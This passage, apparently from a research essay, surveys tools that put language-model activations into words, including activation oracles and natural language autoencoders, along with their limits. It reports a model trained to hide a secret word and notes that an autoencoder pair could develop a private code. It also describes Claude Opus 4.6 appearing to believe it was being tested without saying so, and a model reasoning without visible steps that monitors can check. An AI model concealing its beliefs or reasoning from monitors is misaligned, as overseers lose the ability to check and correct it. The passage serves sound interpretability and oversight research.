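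The objection seems strongest for a base model with no context, whose answer depends heavily on which writer the prompt suggests. It is weaker for a trained assistant that gives compatible answers to 16 different questions about a patient. For the diamond in the vault, whether the internal state counts as a belief matters less than whether it tracks the diamond or what people would conclude about it. An internal record of common opinion could be fairly accurate and uniform across subjects, and could guide what the model writes. So even if a model meets the philosophical conditions for having something like beliefs, those beliefs may not differ from its picture of other people's.

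### Putting internal activity into words

Newer tools describe a model's activity in ordinary language, so researchers don't need to train a separate probe for each question. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced a language model that receives another model's activity and answers questions about it. Its training included predicting the text before or after the point where the activity was recorded. In one test, it had to recover a secret word from a model trained to hide it.

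Secrets are a good test because the answer does not appear in the conversation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that such information is the only kind on which a tool for reading activations could outperform someone reading the transcript. When the answer is in the text, the tool may only be recovering what the model read. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and reports that they also invent things and give vague answers. The paper's changes to the oracles made them more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

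The oracle's reports are also harder to interpret when a belief is common, because the oracle is itself a language model. It has already learned that the capital of Australia is Canberra and that many people think it is Sydney. If it reports that another model believes either answer, it may be drawing on its own knowledge. A secret word avoids this problem because the oracle has no other way to know it.

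An oracle also doesn't indicate how confident to be in its answer. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate this on the secret-word task. If an investigator can list the possible answers in advance, the best method is to have the oracle score each one directly. That suits questions about belief, which often have only two possible answers. Otherwise, the best guide was how often 20 sampled answers agreed, although agreement can't reveal a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

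*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce invented descriptions by reconstructing the text behind a model's internal activity, then having a separate model answer questions about that reconstruction. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. Investigators can inspect the reconstruction, which makes errors easier to spot. However, recovering what a model read doesn't show whether the model believed it.

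Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, use two models. The first describes a language model's activations in words, and the second tries to recreate the activations from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate recreation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this does not directly reward faithful or even readable descriptions, though the descriptions did become more informative during training. In principle, the pair could develop a private code, much like the one ARC feared a reporter might hide in its answers.

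Even so, before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the tool helped researchers find cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. But the tool's descriptions can be ambiguous. "This looks like a test" could be the model's own conclusion or its prediction of what a reader would suspect, and the two would lead to different behaviour only if the model thought the reader was wrong.

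Developers increasingly need such tools. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human reader to check. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but doesn't consider these monitors reliable enough to be its main defence.
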